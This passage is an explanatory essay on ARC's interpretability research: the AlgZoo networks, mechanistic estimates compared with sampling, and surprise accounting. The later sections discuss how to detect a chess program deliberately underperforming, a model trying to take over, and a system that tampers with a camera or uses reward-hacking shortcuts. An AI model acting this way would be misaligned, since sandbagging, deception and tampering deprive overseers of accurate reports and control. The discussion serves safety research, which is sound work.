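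We can test whether a network uses some information by changing its hidden values while leaving the input alone. Given the input (3, 5), the hand-built two-number network ends with hidden values of (2, 0). If we replace them with (0, 2), the values that (5, 3) would produce, its answer switches from position 0 to position 1. Changing a hidden value whose output weights are zero would not affect the answer. Arghal and colleagues' reconstruction of GPT-OSS-20B's map of its grid shows that the model contained that information, but only an intervention like this could show that it used the map to navigate.

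Larger language models also contain answers they don't give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three open-weight models on factual questions that they had to answer from memory. For each question, the researchers paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

One study scored answers by the probability the model gave to their words, and again with a decoder trained on the model's hidden values. The decoder's scores gave a higher $K$, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases the decoder ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model had not produced the right answer once in 1,000 attempts.

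A simple decoder trained on some questions can't store the answers to others, so the facts must have come from the models. This is good evidence that the models weren't ignorant of the facts, but it doesn't show that they had a different aim, because representing an answer without giving it can be a capability failure. People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and we don't conclude that they were withholding it. A model that never produces the right answer in 1,000 attempts probably has a similar difficulty with retrieval.

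### What readers found in the larger network

In unreviewed comments on ARC's post about *AlgZoo*, two readers tried to explain more of the 432-weight network. One fitted the values of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the running maximum, the running second maximum and the time since the maximum occurred. The fit was good, though somewhat worse on some subsets of the data, and the reader called it far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

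Much of this follows from ARC's account. Neuron 1's leave-one-out maximum is sometimes the running maximum and sometimes the running second maximum, depending on when the maximum occurred. ARC explained five neurons, but not neuron 8, so the fit may extend the account a little.

The other reader, who also reported the test with zeroed inputs, found that the network encodes the position of the second-largest number differently depending on whether it comes before or after the largest. The hidden values follow much the same spiral in both cases, and a correction about a quarter as large distinguishes the two orders. Switching off almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy.

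Switching off neurons shows that the network uses nearly all of them. But switching off a neuron removes everything it carries, so this can't show that the network uses the running second maximum in particular. To show that, we would have to set the neurons to the values they would have had with a different second maximum, and check that the answer changed to match.

A reply in the thread asked whether the second reader could use the argument to estimate the network's accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. ARC's standard of explanation depends on the difference between deducing correlations and observing them.

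### Estimates that don't trust samples

ARC wants a mechanistic estimate, which is a prediction of a model's behaviour deduced from its weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which ARC published, explains the idea at greater length. It doesn't claim to speak for the whole organisation, and it admits that "mechanistic" has no clear definition yet. The usual rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, even for parts of a network. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled lists, we may not assume that they are correlated in general. The first reader's fit may be accurate, but it breaks this rule.

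The post illustrates the rule by asking whether more numbers up to $2^{30}$ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 530 have an even number of prime factors. Someone relying on the sample estimates that 53% of all the numbers do. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the two cases are equally common and that the results for different numbers are unrelated. It therefore applies the 1,000 results only to the numbers checked, and its estimate for the whole range stays at almost exactly 50%.

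That assumption could be wrong. ARC believes that when it is, there is always a reason, which someone could state and add to the estimator as advice. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls such an explanation $\pi$ and uses it to estimate a network's average output.

To judge an estimate, ARC compares its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing. With $m$ random lists, sampling estimates the 95.3% accuracy of the larger network with an average squared error of

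$$\frac{0.953\times 0.047}{m}\approx\frac{0.045}{m}$$

Guessing an accuracy of 10%, because there are ten positions, would be a mechanistic estimate of a sort. Its squared error is about 0.73, roughly 16 times the error from testing the network on a single list. Guessing 95% would have a very small error, but only by luck. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy, and averaging the method's error over many noisy copies of the network.

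ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling at estimating the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights. Training makes weights far from random, so an estimator for a trained network needs advice about the structure that training put there. According to the post, ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

### Forty bits for ten weights

Beating sampling doesn't require fully understanding the model. ARC judges full understanding by surprise accounting, which it set out in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. An explanation's total surprise is the surprise of the facts it relies on, plus the surprise that remains once we accept the explanation. ARC considers a model fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

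Without an explanation, 1,000 right answers from the two-number network would be as surprising as 1,000 coin tosses that all came up heads, or 1,000 bits. ARC's explanation replaces these with a few facts about the weights:

| Fact about the two-number network | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 bits |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 bits |
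| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions away from the diagonal | 4 bits |
| The coefficients' near equality in the two regions on the diagonal | about 22 bits |
| Total | about 40 bits |

Rescaling the neurons adds nothing to the total surprise, since it works for any weights. Almost no surprise remains afterwards, because the calculated error rate is nearly exact. The total stays at about 40 bits however many lists we test. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

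The figure depends on conventions, such as counting a sign as one bit, which assumes that plus and minus were equally likely beforehand. In discussing a similar count for logic circuits, ARC acknowledged that the choice of what to treat as equally likely is somewhat arbitrary and an obstacle to making the method precise.

The network with 432 weights remains unexplained by both measures. At 16 bits each, its weights hold 6,912 bits, so the optimisation that selected them can't exceed that. Checking the network's regions one at a time, at one bit each, would reach that limit after 6,912 regions, and there could be as many as $2^{160}$. ARC found meanings for five neurons that avoid the need to check each region, but it hasn't turned them into an estimate that competes with sampling, which it would consider a major breakthrough.

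In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, someone replying on ARC's behalf said that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would be a huge milestone, and one reader claimed to have done so already. According to the reader, the network errs only when two numbers next to each other in rank are too close for it to tell apart, which would mean it compares numbers imprecisely. The code is private, and a language model wrote the summary. The summary reports an accuracy of 0.953019 both when calculated from the weights and when estimated by sampling. Two independent figures would be expected to agree so closely only if the sample contained more than a hundred billion lists, so the "calculated" figure may well come from the same sampled lists.

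According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible inspection of its code reveals more than its outputs do. Some networks' weights may be scrambled this way, and looking inside those networks would add nothing. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it appears. This might reveal how a network came to ignore the last number, but it can't show whether the two-number network looks for the smallest number or the second-largest, because training would have gone through exactly the same steps for either task.

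### A chess program that isn't trying

A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what a mechanistic explanation of a chess program such as Leela Chess Zero would look like, and whether it would contain the rules of chess. The reply, apparently Christiano's, was that the explanation should predict how often the program beats a given opponent from a given position, with less computation than it would take to play many games. If the program decides not to play well in certain situations, the explanation should also help people recognise when this happens.

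The reader wondered how this would work, since nobody could read the program's goals in such an explanation. The reply conceded that "the word 'trying' will never appear in any outputs from this system." But the predicted chance of winning would be lower in games where the program isn't trying, because whatever "trying" consists of helps make winning likely. Similarly, the estimator's output would never state that a model is trying to take over, but it could show a sudden rise in the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong.

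A drop in a program's estimated chance of winning doesn't by itself show whether the program is unwilling or unable to win. The estimate could fall to 30% because the program stopped trying, lost its queen, or reached a kind of endgame it plays badly.

Several estimates might separate them. Suppose that, from the same position, the predicted chance is 30% against an opponent with one name and 90% against an equally strong opponent with another name. Then the program can evidently play the position, but something irrelevant to chess is stopping it when it faces the first opponent. The Codex definition of misalignment relies on similar evidence that a model can do the task and distinguishes between situations. An experimenter could get the same result by playing enough games under both names, but would have to think of testing the name. An efficient estimator could check far more such changes,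 including some too rare to turn up in a sample.

If a program plays below its strength in every game, no change of opponent or position will reveal this. We could then ask how changing certain weights would raise the estimate. According to the reply, an explanation should help us find changes that make poor play less likely. But as with elicitation, there is no natural boundary between restoring an ability and creating one.

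ARC may not need that boundary. It hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small, whether the model is unwilling or unable to behave well. This is a sensible safety plan, but it doesn't tell us whether the model knew what its designers wanted.

A former ARC researcher once thought that explanations would have to be limited to what the AI knows. The researcher saw no way to reach such explanations from work on the second-argmax networks, since it makes no sense to ask what those networks understand. ARC now aims to capture all of a network's learned structure, whether or not it counts as knowledge.

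### Is the designers' intent in the weights?

Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* objected that alignment is a relation between the model, the people it serves, what they meant, the circumstances and the results, not a property of the model. The same model following the same instruction literally can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another. To judge whether an employee did what a manager intended, we need to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether the employee could have asked. The commenter argued that a complete account of a model's computation would leave out these facts, and that we couldn't learn from it which details of the computation matter.

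To estimate a model's accuracy, someone has to decide what counts as a right answer. For the small networks in ARC's *AlgZoo*, the programmers decided. ARC lists "something to align to" as a separate part of its plan, and has given it very little thought recently.

A reader in the thread asked a related question about what would preserve the intended meaning of a safety property when it is turned into a loss function, and Christiano appears to have replied. ARC currently works on computations, which have a precise meaning, and next plans to study observable events that are still easy to define. Harder cases involve things without a good definition, such as the presence of a diamond, which ARC would like to define as whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe. According to the reply, this is far from a complete story.

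That would help with diamonds, but it is less likely to help with a manager's purpose. People can usually agree afterwards whether a diamond was there, but a manager may not have decided what an instruction meant in a case nobody foresaw.

Inspection could show whether a model knows what people want, so the objection goes too far if it implies otherwise. An employee's knowledge of what an employer wants is in the employee's head, even though the wish itself is not. Likewise, a language model's weights could contain a representation of what its designers wanted, and an intervention could show whether it affects the model's choices. Someone would still have to ask the designers whether the representation is correct. The second-argmax networks contain no such representation.

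### Right answers for the wrong reasons

On (3, 9, 5), a network that picks the position after the largest number gives the right answer for a bad reason. ARC has long hoped to detect such cases with what it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. If we understood why a model usually gets a low loss, we might notice when it gets a low loss on some input through a different mechanism. For example, a system that guards a diamond might usually get a low loss because the diamond is safe, but on one occasion because the system tampered with the camera.

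In ARC's 2026 post, the author says the hope makes sense in English, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. The author can't begin to explain how it would work and doubts anyone else at ARC could spell it out, though many colleagues remain optimistic. The project is mostly on hold while ARC studies why models get a low loss.

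The post suggests that the method, if it worked, would solve both deception and reward hacking. It could catch a shortcut that a model starts using after training has taught it an honest method. But if the second-largest number nearly always followed the largest in the training lists, stepping to the right of the largest would be the usual reason for the network's low loss, and its answer on (3, 9, 5) would not be an anomaly. We could call that reason wrong only by comparing it with the task the designers had in mind.
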